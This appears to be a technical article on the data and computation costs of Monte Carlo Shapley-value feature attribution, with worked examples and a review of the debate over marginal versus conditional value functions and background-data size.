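# The cost of Monte Carlo Shapley estimation in feature attribution: data requirements and computation

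## What is a Shapley attribution, and what must be computed to get one?

A trained machine-learning model takes a list of input variables, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or the expected price of a house. Feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each feature a positive or negative number for how much it contributed. Shapley attributions calculate these numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff.

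The rule requires the model's output for many combinations of features, including some with features missing. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so the missing values have to be filled in, usually from data. Evaluating many combinations also means running the model many times. The data and computation requirements are separate, and Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces an exhaustive calculation with a random sample, mainly affects the computation.

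Let $f$ be the trained model, $n$ the number of its features and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input whose prediction $f(x)$ needs explaining. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the passenger records of the Titanic. The prior probability of survival is 32%. For one passenger, an adult woman travelling third class, a simple probabilistic model predicts 67%, and the explanation has to account for the difference. Her sex is the only feature that raises the prediction. Travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

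Changing one feature at a time and measuring the change in output gives the wrong attributions when features overlap. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two binary features is 1, and the input is (1, 1). Hiding either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other guarantees it. Both features therefore score zero, although together they are the whole reason for the output. In a later paper, *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) conclude that a general method has to perturb every subset of the features. That requirement accounts for most of the computation.

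### Coalitions and the value function

A coalition $S$ is a set of features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$ is the change in output when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$.

In game theory, the value function $v$ is given as part of the game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work, where $v(S)$ is the profit when the group $S$ turns up. A trained model doesn't come with a value function and accepts only complete inputs, so whoever wants the explanation must first decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

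The simplest decision is to pick a baseline, a single fixed input $b$ whose values replace those of the absent features. The value of a coalition is then the model's output on a hybrid input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}),$$

where $x_S$ holds the real values of the present features and $b_{\bar S}$ the baseline values of the absent ones. Each coalition value takes one model call, meaning one run of the model on one complete input. Other value functions draw the replacements from data, and the choice among them changes the attributions.

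### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to all the coalitions that do not already contain it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. The weights look arbitrary until one rewrites the sum in terms of orderings. Start with every feature absent and add the features one by one in some order $\pi$. Feature $i$ makes one marginal contribution along the way, to the set $\mathrm{Pre}_i^\pi$ of features that came before it. Average that contribution over all $n!$ possible orders:

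$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i^\pi)\bigr].$$

The two expressions are equal by a counting argument, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) spell out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For a coalition $S$ to be the set that precedes $i$, its members must come first, in any of $|S|!$ orders, then $i$, then the remaining features, in any of $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Multiplying these two counts and dividing by $n!$ gives the weight in the first formula. With three features, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features each get weight 1/3, and the two coalitions of a single other feature each get 1/6. The coalitions of each size have a total weight of $1/n$, however many there are. Permutation sampling, the oldest Monte Carlo method for this problem, uses the second formula but averages over a random sample of the orders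 instead of all of them.

The reason for using this particular average is a uniqueness theorem. Only the Shapley value divides the payoff in a way that satisfies four axioms for every possible value function.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Null player (or dummy): a feature that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
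- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.

Efficiency matters most for reading the numbers. Game theorists usually set $v(\emptyset) = 0$, since a company with no employees at work earns nothing. A model with every feature absent still returns something, so the payoff to divide is the difference between the prediction and that output:

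$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset).$$

The reference value $v(\emptyset)$ is the prediction at the baseline, or an average prediction when data replace the baseline. A Shapley attribution explains the difference between the model's prediction and this reference value, so two people who use different references can get different attributions for the same prediction without either being wrong.

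The theorem applies to a value function that has already been chosen. Chen and colleagues point out that every variant of the method satisfies the axioms for its own game, so we cannot use the axioms to choose between value functions.

### A worked example

Let the model be $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0, 0)$. The prediction is 3 and the reference value is 0. Three features have $2^3 = 8$ coalitions, and evaluating each one takes one model call.

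| Coalition $S$ | Input to the model | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Feature 1 adds 2 to the value of every coalition it joins. It raises the value from 0 to 2 when it joins the empty coalition, {2} or {3}, and from 1 to 3 when it joins {2, 3}. The weights sum to one, so $\phi_1 = 2$.

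Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to {1}. It adds 1 to {3}, which has weight 1/6, and 1 to {1, 3}, which has weight 1/3. So

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 0 + \tfrac16 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1 = \tfrac12.$$

Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so $\phi_3 = \tfrac12$ as well, and the three attributions sum to 3, as efficiency requires. Averaging over the orderings gives the same result. Feature 2 adds 1 only when feature 3 precedes it, which happens in three of the six orderings, so its average contribution is $\tfrac12$.

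The axioms alone would also have given the attributions here, without the weights. Additivity lets us split the model into $2x_1$ and $x_2x_3$. In the first part, features 2 and 3 are null players, so feature 1 gets the whole 2. In the second, feature 1 is a null player and the other two are symmetric, so they share the 1 equally. The general proof of uniqueness, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, likewise breaks any value function into pieces of this kind and uses the axioms to divide each one. This shortcut requires the formula for $f$, so someone who can only query the model has to collect the table.

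Removing one feature at a time from the full input would have given 2, 1 and 1, a total of 4 for a prediction only 3 above the baseline, because this procedure counts the product $x_2x_3$ twice. In the either-or model, the same procedure gave too small a total.

An estimate can satisfy efficiency exactly and still divide the credit badly, so checking the sum can't show whether the sample was large enough. In the example, using only the order 1, 2, 3 instead of all six orders would give feature 1 an attribution of 2, feature 2 nothing and feature 3 the full 1. These also sum to 3, because the steps along any order add up to the difference between the reference and the prediction, but two of the three attributions are off by 0.5.

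### From game theory to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in his 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*. Game theory at the time assumed that players could evaluate every prospect open to them, which should include the prospect of having to play a game, but for many games it offered no way to do so. Shapley based the value on three axioms, which Sobolev lists in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The first combines two modern axioms. It requires that if a group of players determines the payoff of every coalition, the members' shares add up to exactly the group's worth. This implies efficiency and leaves nothing for players outside the group.

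Early applications to statistical models handled absent features by retraining the model without them, once for every subset, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2009. In 2010 they instead kept one trained classifier, filled in absent features with randomly chosen values, and sampled orderings of the features rather than going through all of them. This method needed only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it could run on any classifier. Their 2013 paper also covered regression models and included an experiment with 122 participants, in which the explanations improved people's understanding of the model.

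The name most practitioners know, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee's later paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing explanation methods had the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations. Lundberg and Lee showed that, within that form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the constant and the attributions add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes without reducing any of that feature's marginal contributions. They also introduced KernelSHAP, which estimates all the attributions at once by a weighted regression on sampled coalitions. As they acknowledge, the uniqueness result was largely an old one applied to a new class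 of methods. KernelSHAP was a more practical contribution, since it needed fewer runs of the model than the earlier sampling method for similar accuracy.

### What the computation costs

Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty of the subject to two sources: how to remove a feature, and how to estimate the Shapley value without going through every coalition. Both show up in the running time. For any method that treats the model as a black box, the total is roughly a product of four factors:

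total time = predictions explained × coalitions evaluated × background rows per coalition × time per model call

The third factor is 1 when a single baseline replaces the absent features. More often the replacements come from background data, a set of $B$ real inputs, usually rows of the training set. The SHAP software library's documentation calls this the background dataset and describes its purpose as "integrating out features". The model runs once for each row, with the absent features taken from that row, and $v(S)$ is the average of the $B$ outputs. The three-feature example took 1 × 8 × 1 = 8 calls. With 100 background rows it would take 701 calls rather than 800, because the full coalition has no features to replace and needs only one call.

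| Factor | What sets it | Questions that turn on it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions explained | One disputed decision, or every output of a running system | Whether continuous monitoring is affordable; whether training an explainer in advance pays off |
| Coalitions evaluated | $2^n$ for the exact value, or a budget $m$ that the user chooses | How fast exact computation grows; how much random sampling and its refinements save |
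| Background rows per coalition | 1 for a baseline, $B$ for background data | Why the method needs data, how many rows are enough, what to do without any |
| Time per model call | The size of the model and the hardware | What large language models cost; whether a model's internal structure offers a shortcut |

Exact computation is difficult because the second factor, the number of coalitions, doubles with every added feature. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly reports exact values only for datasets with few features. Sampling reduces the number of coalitions, but the other three factors still multiply whatever remains. With a model that needs one millisecond per call, 100 background rows, a budget of 2,000 coalitions and 1,000 predictions to explain, the total is 200 million calls, or about 56 hours of computation.

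*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect the answers of large language models, with one model call per coalition. Exact values would have required $2^{100}$ coalitions for each question, but the main experiment sampled 200 for each of its 285 questions. Even with this sampling, it took 57,000 calls per model, or 285,000 for the five models, and two follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1,425,000.

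The product excludes the arithmetic that turns coalition values into attributions, such as the regression in KernelSHAP, but this arithmetic matters little when the model is slow. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies Shapley values to banks' forecasts, estimates that the main computation for $M$ sampled coalitions is about $M$ times that of one forecast run, provided the bank already has the two forecasts it wants to compare. Running the forecasts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of runs.

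Halving any one of the four factors halves the time, but the effect on the result depends on which factor is reduced. Using fewer coalitions makes the estimate of $\phi_i$ noisier but leaves $v$ unchanged. Cutting the background rows from 100 to 10 removes nine tenths of the calls, but it also changes $v(S)$, because an average over ten rows is a different and usually worse approximation of the average over the input distribution. Sampling more coalitions does not correct this error. A user who can only query someone else's model may also have no background rows to use.

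## Why does a Shapley attribution need training data or the input distribution?

Most models cannot run with a feature missing. For example, a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, duration and cast has no output for a film whose cast is unknown. Computing $v(S)$ for any coalition $S$ that leaves out features therefore requires an assumption about those features, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*.

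A model processes a placeholder for a missing feature, such as a zero or a special code, as an ordinary value unless its developers trained it with that placeholder. A zero in the income column, for example, means an income of zero. Developers can train a model to accept missing features, but someone explaining a model already in use can't change its training, so they have to fill in missing features with actual values.

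### Three value functions

There are three standard ways to choose those values:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $X$ is a random input from the input distribution. The marginal average draws the absent features without regard to the present ones. The conditional average uses only inputs that share the present features' values. If weight is present and body mass index is absent, the marginal version pairs the weight with the index of anyone in the data, while the conditional version uses only the indices of people with that weight. The two versions agree when the features are independent. Much of the literature calls marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

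The baseline version requires one complete input and no other information. The marginal version requires the joint distribution of the absent features for every coalition, which sounds like a great deal, but one set of $B$ complete rows supplies all of it:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_S, x^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

The rows can come from any sample of the relevant distribution, not only the data used to train the model. Chen and colleagues allow training or test data.

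Copying all the absent features from the same row preserves the relationships among them. Some methods draw each absent feature separately, which can change even the reference value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that returns $x_1x_2$ when the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. Its mean prediction is 0.5 over whole rows, but 0.25 if we draw the two features independently.

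The conditional version needs the most information about the input distribution. An exact calculation would require $2^n$ different distributions, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, and a dataset doesn't supply them directly. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Few people in any dataset have exactly that height, and perhaps only the person whose prediction we are explaining does. Practitioners therefore fit an additional model to data. They may assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, train a generative network to fill in the absent features, or train a surrogate to reproduce the original model's predictions with some features hidden.

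### How the background rows change the attributions

The worked example used the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2x_3$, the input (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), and gave attributions of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. We now replace the baseline with two background rows, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and compute marginal values.

| Coalition $S$ | Output with row (0, 0, 0) | Output with row (1, 1, 0) | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
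| none | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| {2, 3} | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Feature 1 now adds 1 to every coalition instead of 2, so its attribution is 1. Feature 2 adds 0.5 when feature 3 is present and nothing otherwise, so its attribution is 0.25. Feature 3 gets 0.75. Marginal Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values for the individual rows, so we can get the same numbers more quickly by averaging. The row (0, 0, 0) gives (2, 0.5, 0.5), as before. The row (1, 1, 0) matches the input in features 1 and 2, so the whole difference goes to feature 3, giving (0, 0, 1). The average of these two attributions is (1, 0.25, 0.75).

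The attributions now sum to 2 instead of 3. They add up to the prediction minus the mean prediction over the background rows, and the two new rows have predictions of 0 and 2, with a mean of 1. The model and the input are the same as before, so the change in the sum comes entirely from the new rows.

Features 2 and 3 have the same role in the formula and the same value in the input, but feature 3 gets three times as much credit because both rows have $x_3 = 0$, while one of them already has $x_2 = 1$. Sundararajan and Najmi count a similar case, with a model that simply adds two features, as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree. They argue that a value farther from its average should get more credit because it contributes more to the prediction's departure from its own average. That seems right if the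 question is why this prediction is unusual, but a prediction can only be unusual compared with some population. Chen and colleagues point out that a user can choose the population deliberately. If the background data are older men, the attributions for an older man's predicted mortality explain how he differs from other older men, and his age and sex will account for little.

The same two rows are too few to estimate conditional values. Only (1, 1, 0) has $x_1 = 1$, so the estimate of $v_{\text{cond}}(\{1\})$ would use a single prediction. Neither row has $x_3 = 1$, so they provide no estimate of $v_{\text{cond}}(\{3\})$.

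### Why invented inputs near the explained one don't help

A user without data can't get useful background rows by slightly changing the explained input, as Idé and Abe (2023) explain in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*. The attributions divide up the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over the background. If every background row is close to the explained input, its prediction is usually close too, so this difference is close to zero.

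We can follow this in the example. Take a single background row a small distance $h$ below the input in every feature, $(1-h, 1-h, 1-h)$. The attributions are

$$\phi_1 = 2h, \qquad \phi_2 = \phi_3 = h - \tfrac{h^2}{2}.$$

At $h = 1$ these are the original 2, 0.5 and 0.5. At $h = 0.1$ they are 0.2, 0.095 and 0.095. As $h$ goes to zero, so do all three, because each coalition's value approaches $f(x)$ and adding a feature no longer changes it. Idé and Abe draw the same conclusion for a general distribution concentrated at the input. They work out the limit in detail for the expected integrated gradient under a Gaussian with shrinking variance. They show that this closely related attribution method agrees with the Shapley value up to second-order terms.

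Dividing the attributions by $h$ before taking the limit gives the slopes of $f$ at the input, here 2, 1 and 1. LIME, which fits a linear model to the predictions around one input, estimates slopes of this kind and therefore needs no training data. But a slope only describes how the prediction would respond to a small change. Explaining why the prediction differs from a typical one requires some information about what is typical.

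### Why sampling coalitions leaves the data requirement in place

Monte Carlo estimation doesn't remove the need for training data or the input distribution, because it only reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate. Computing the value of each sampled coalition still requires filling in its absent features.

Beechey and colleagues write out a sampling formula in which the data requirement is easy to see. Draw a random order of the features and let $C$ be the set that comes before feature $i$. Draw one input $x'$ that matches $x$ on $C$ and on feature $i$, and another input $x''$ that matches it on $C$ only. Repeat this $K$ times and average the differences:

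$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(x'^{(k)}) - f(x''^{(k)})\bigr].$$

The values of the absent features in both inputs come from the input distribution, in this case the conditional one. A larger $K$ brings the estimate closer to the Shapley value for whatever distribution the user draws from, even if it is the wrong one. In our example, a user whose only background row is (0, 0, 0) could sample a million orders, and the estimate would still approach (2, 0.5, 0.5). The user would need the other row to get (1, 0.25, 0.75).

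### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

The marginal version began as an approximation of the conditional one. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but it was hard to compute, so they assumed independent features and used the marginal expectation instead. Kumar and colleagues compared the definitions of several methods with their algorithms, and found that both KernelSHAP and the earlier sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the conditional version but compute the marginal one. Researchers still disagree about whether the approximation needs correcting.

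Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is correct and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates is a mistake. Their example is a model that ignores its second feature, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each value, 0 or 1, occurs half the time. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the reference value is 0.5. The conditional version uses the fact that $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and each feature gets 0.25. Under the marginal version, $v(\{2\})$ stays at 0.5, so feature 1 gets the whole 0.5 and the unused feature gets zero.

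A causal argument supports the marginal value function. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To measure the effect of some inputs, we set them by hand. Doing so gives us no information about the other inputs, so we should draw those from their ordinary distribution, as the marginal value function does.

Conditional Shapley values also give credit to unused features in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used three of the ten features. The other seven still received non-zero attributions. An auditor relying on these attributions could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't.

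The first objection to marginal values is that computing them can require running the model on inputs that don't occur in the data. In the two-row background, features 1 and 2 are always equal, yet computing $v(\{1\})$ runs the model on (1, 0, 0), where they differ. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. Replacing that product with one from another row almost always creates an impossible input, and nothing in training determined what the model should return for it. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who deliberately exploited this by building models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

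Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often such inputs lead to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if its five largest attributions went to those five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. Combining features from different rows had created artificial outliers, which distorted the coalition values.

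This is the strongest evidence for the conditional version, because the correct answer was known. But Frye and colleagues designed the distribution and could sample from it exactly. A practitioner has to estimate it, and errors in that estimate would weaken the case for the conditional version.

Another of their experiments supports both sides. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal value for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional values hardly changed. The zero is a fair description of the function, because the penalty had taught the network not to respond to the sex field, but it is almost no evidence that the model's treatment of men and women had changed, since nearly all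 the predictions were the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, which favours marginal values. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to understand the disease rather than the model, so conditional values are useful because they also give credit to correlated genes.

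They tested both cases. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set up to ten of them to their averages one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The gene experiment was a fairer test. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients, and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. They also found that the elastic net, another regression method, spreads credit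 over correlated genes by itself, so a biologist could get some of the same benefit by changing the model.

Kumar and colleagues are more critical and call the choice a "catch-22". They object to the distributions that the conditional version requires and to its dependence on which features the user lists. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of B to a dataset with features A and B. Feature A then comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its attribution can change even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Two auditors could therefore get different attributions for the same model if only one of them listed a redundant feature.

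In 2026 there is still no agreed convention for choosing between conditional and marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional formulation as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. A reader who sees only "Shapley values" can't tell which was computed, and Sarpong and Commey reasonably ask authors to report the value function with the result. The choice also affects the data requirement, since marginal values need a sample of rows and conditional values usually need a sample plus a second model fitted to it.

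### Can a single baseline replace the data?

Sundararajan and Najmi propose using a single baseline, which avoids both the dispute and the data requirement. Baseline Shapley values don't depend on any distribution, and features that the model ignores always get zero. The user can also choose a baseline that suits the question. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline that shares the applicant's age and other fixed characteristics gives all the credit to features the applicant could change.

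Choosing a baseline is difficult when the question has no obvious one. In the worked example, feature 1 has the largest attribution, 2, with the baseline (0, 0, 0), but an attribution of 0 with the baseline (1, 1, 0). Chen and colleagues show that an all-zero baseline can make the result depend on how someone coded the data. In their linear model, a man's sex has an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Using averages instead of zeros solves this for a linear model, but the baseline then represents a person who is half male and half female, and computing the averages still requires data. In images, a pixel that matches the baseline always gets an attribution of 0, however much it matters.

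Idé and Abe add that data with several separate peaks may have no natural default value. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves concede that sometimes no baseline is more compelling than another, and suggest averaging over random baselines in those cases. If the baselines come from the data, this averaging gives the marginal version again.

A single baseline removes the need for data when the user has a meaningful reference input. For a bank comparing two runs of a forecast, the earlier run is the obvious baseline. Without such an input, the user can still compute baseline attributions but has little reason to choose one baseline over another.

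### Levels of access

The seriousness of the data requirement depends on what the user can see. Idé and Abe distinguish three settings, and the user can query the model in all of them.

| Setting | What the user can see besides the model's outputs |
|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals and its training data |
| Grey-box | The internals only |
| Doubly black-box | Neither |

Their example of a doubly black-box user is the owner of a building whose monitoring system predicts energy use from measurements such as outside temperature and humidity. Different vendors supplied the parts using proprietary technology, so the owner may know neither the model nor its training data. The owner can query the model as often as necessary, but the queries only return predictions for inputs the owner supplies and do not reveal which inputs are common.

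Access to a model's internals usually doesn't remove the need for data, because a network's weights aren't a sample of its inputs. Tree models are a partial exception because they can store how many training rows reached each leaf. One version of TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, uses these counts in place of background data. This version is meant to estimate conditional values, but Frye and colleagues found that its results were closer to marginal ones.

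Idé and Abe conclude that Shapley values are unavailable in the doubly black-box setting, because the formula averages over the true input distribution and the user has neither that distribution nor a sample from it. They say they adopt the conditional definition, but their equations hold the present features fixed and integrate over the marginal distribution of the absent ones. The conclusion holds for both definitions, since conditional values require at least as much knowledge of the input distribution as marginal ones.

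The owner could still compute baseline values by choosing a reference input. The owner could also log the building's sensor readings and use them as background rows. The attributions would then explain how today's prediction differs from the average prediction over the logged period, which may be what the owner wants to know if the system was working normally then. A user with one unusual input and no log can't get background rows this way.

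For that user, Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, propose a different value function, which applies when the model's output is an anomaly score $e$, a number that is high for abnormal inputs:

$$v(S) = \min_{y \text{ near } x,\; y_S = x_S} e(y).$$

This Shapley method for anomalies keeps the present features fixed and adjusts the absent ones until the input looks as normal as possible. Its designers chose this approach partly because conditional distributions are unreliable for anomalies, which lie outside the data used to estimate them. The calculation doesn't use the training data, but it still relies on the information about normal inputs that $e$ gained from being fitted. An ordinary prediction, such as a building's energy use, contains no such measure of normality. For that case, Idé and Abe replace Shapley values with their own method, likelihood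 compensation, which requires neither training data nor a baseline.

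## How much data is enough, and what goes wrong with too little?

The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether the Shapley values are marginal or conditional. For marginal values, the user can calculate the error for any number of background rows, and about a thousand rows often make it tolerable. For conditional values, so few rows match the explained input that no realistic dataset is large enough without further assumptions.

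### The error of a background average

The marginal value of a coalition is an average of the model's outputs over $B$ background rows. Suppose the rows are independent draws from the input distribution and the outputs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The sum of $B$ outputs then has variance $B\sigma^2$, so their average has variance $\sigma^2/B$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of this:

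$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

If the outputs are probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 rows give a standard error of 0.02 and 10,000 rows give 0.002. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many model calls. The 56-hour job in the first section used 100 rows per coalition, and with 10,000 rows it would take more than seven months. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so a model with 500 features needs no more rows than one with five if their outputs vary equally.

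The attributions follow the same rule, but $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the baseline Shapley values for the individual rows. In the worked example, suppose the rows (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) each make up half of the population. Feature 1 gets 2 against the first row and 0 against the second, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. With 100 rows, its standard error is 0.1, or 10% of the attribution. With two rows drawn at random, there is a 50% chance that both are the same, in which case the attributions are (2, 0.5, 0.5) or (0, 0, 1) instead of (1, 0.25, 0.75).

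In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) quote a rule of thumb that 100 points give a 10% relative error and 10,000 give 1%. The rule holds for feature 1 because its spread is as large as its attribution. The relative error can be far larger when an attribution is close to zero.

Idé and Abe observed this in a two-dimensional test. They explained the model $f(x) = 2\cos(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)$ at the input (0.5, 0). They drew ten datasets of 100 points each, uniformly from a square from −4 to 4 in both features. The Shapley scores varied visibly from one dataset to the next, while the scores from LIME, which uses no background data, hardly changed.

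Under the uniform distribution, all four coalitions have a value of zero, so both exact marginal attributions are zero. With 100 rows, three of the four values are still exactly zero, because $\cos(\pi/2)$ and $\sin(0)$ are both zero. Only the reference value $v(\emptyset)$, the average prediction over the rows, has sampling error, with a standard error of 0.1. Half of that error goes into each attribution, so each has a standard error of 0.05 and a sign that depends on which rows were drawn. Idé and Abe deliberately chose a wide distribution to imitate sparse data, so the test doesn't measure how common the problem is.

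Their second test used the real Boston Housing data, with 13 features and a random forest. They drew ten samples of 100 rows with replacement from the training set and used each to explain the same unusual district. For the average number of rooms, the standard deviation across the ten samples was larger than the attribution. Increasing the samples to 200 rows made no real difference, which is expected from the formula, since doubling the rows reduces the standard error by only 29%.

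Published advice on background size is imprecise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more stable SHAP values and feature rankings. It recommends using as many rows as the user's computing resources allow, after a pilot run with about 100 to estimate the computation needed, but leaves the best size as an open question. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that the 2022 study saw this improvement as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows. It also warns that explanations can be inconsistent even when the prediction is confident.

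*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of the error on bike-rental and census data, each with fewer than 20 features. The researchers explained 100 predictions using 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows and compared the attributions with those from the whole training set. For marginal values, the error levelled off at about 1,000 rows, where the formula gives an error of 3% of the spread. All of this assumes that the rows come from the distribution the user cares about. If the system has changed since the rows were collected, they add an error that collecting more of them won't remove.

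### Random rows, cluster averages and thinning

Chen and colleagues advise drawing the rows at random when the background is large and considering k-means clustering when it is small. K-means sorts the data into $k$ groups of similar rows and represents each group by its average, so even a short summary covers the rarer parts of the data.

But cluster averages may not be real inputs, which can introduce a bias that random rows don't have. In the earlier example, the model was $x_1x_2$, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) were equally common, and the mean prediction was 0.5. A single random row gives a prediction of 0 or 1, which averages to 0.5 over repeated draws. A single cluster has the average (0.5, 0.5), where the model always returns 0.25. Using two clusters removes the bias in this example, and a linear model has no bias if each cluster is weighted by its size.

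Baniecki and colleagues tested kernel thinning, which selects real rows so that the averages of smooth functions over the selection stay close to their averages over the full dataset. A coalition's value is an average of this kind, so it should stay close too. On five datasets, they treated the explanation from the full validation set as the truth and compared thinned samples with random ones of the same size. Thinning reduced the error by 20–45%. By the square-root rule, random sampling would need two to three times as many rows to reduce the error by 30–40%, which agrees with the saving they report. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, so thinning adds little computation. They found no consistent benefit from k-medoids, a form of clustering that also selects real rows, and they did not test k-means.

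### Why matching rows run out

Estimating conditional values requires rows that share the values of the present features. With $N$ rows of independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, an expected $N/2^k$ rows match on $k$ features. The table uses $N = 100{,}000$ and assumes the outputs of the matching rows have a spread of 0.2.

| Present features | Expected matching rows | Standard error of $v(S)$ |
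|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.1 | usually no estimate |

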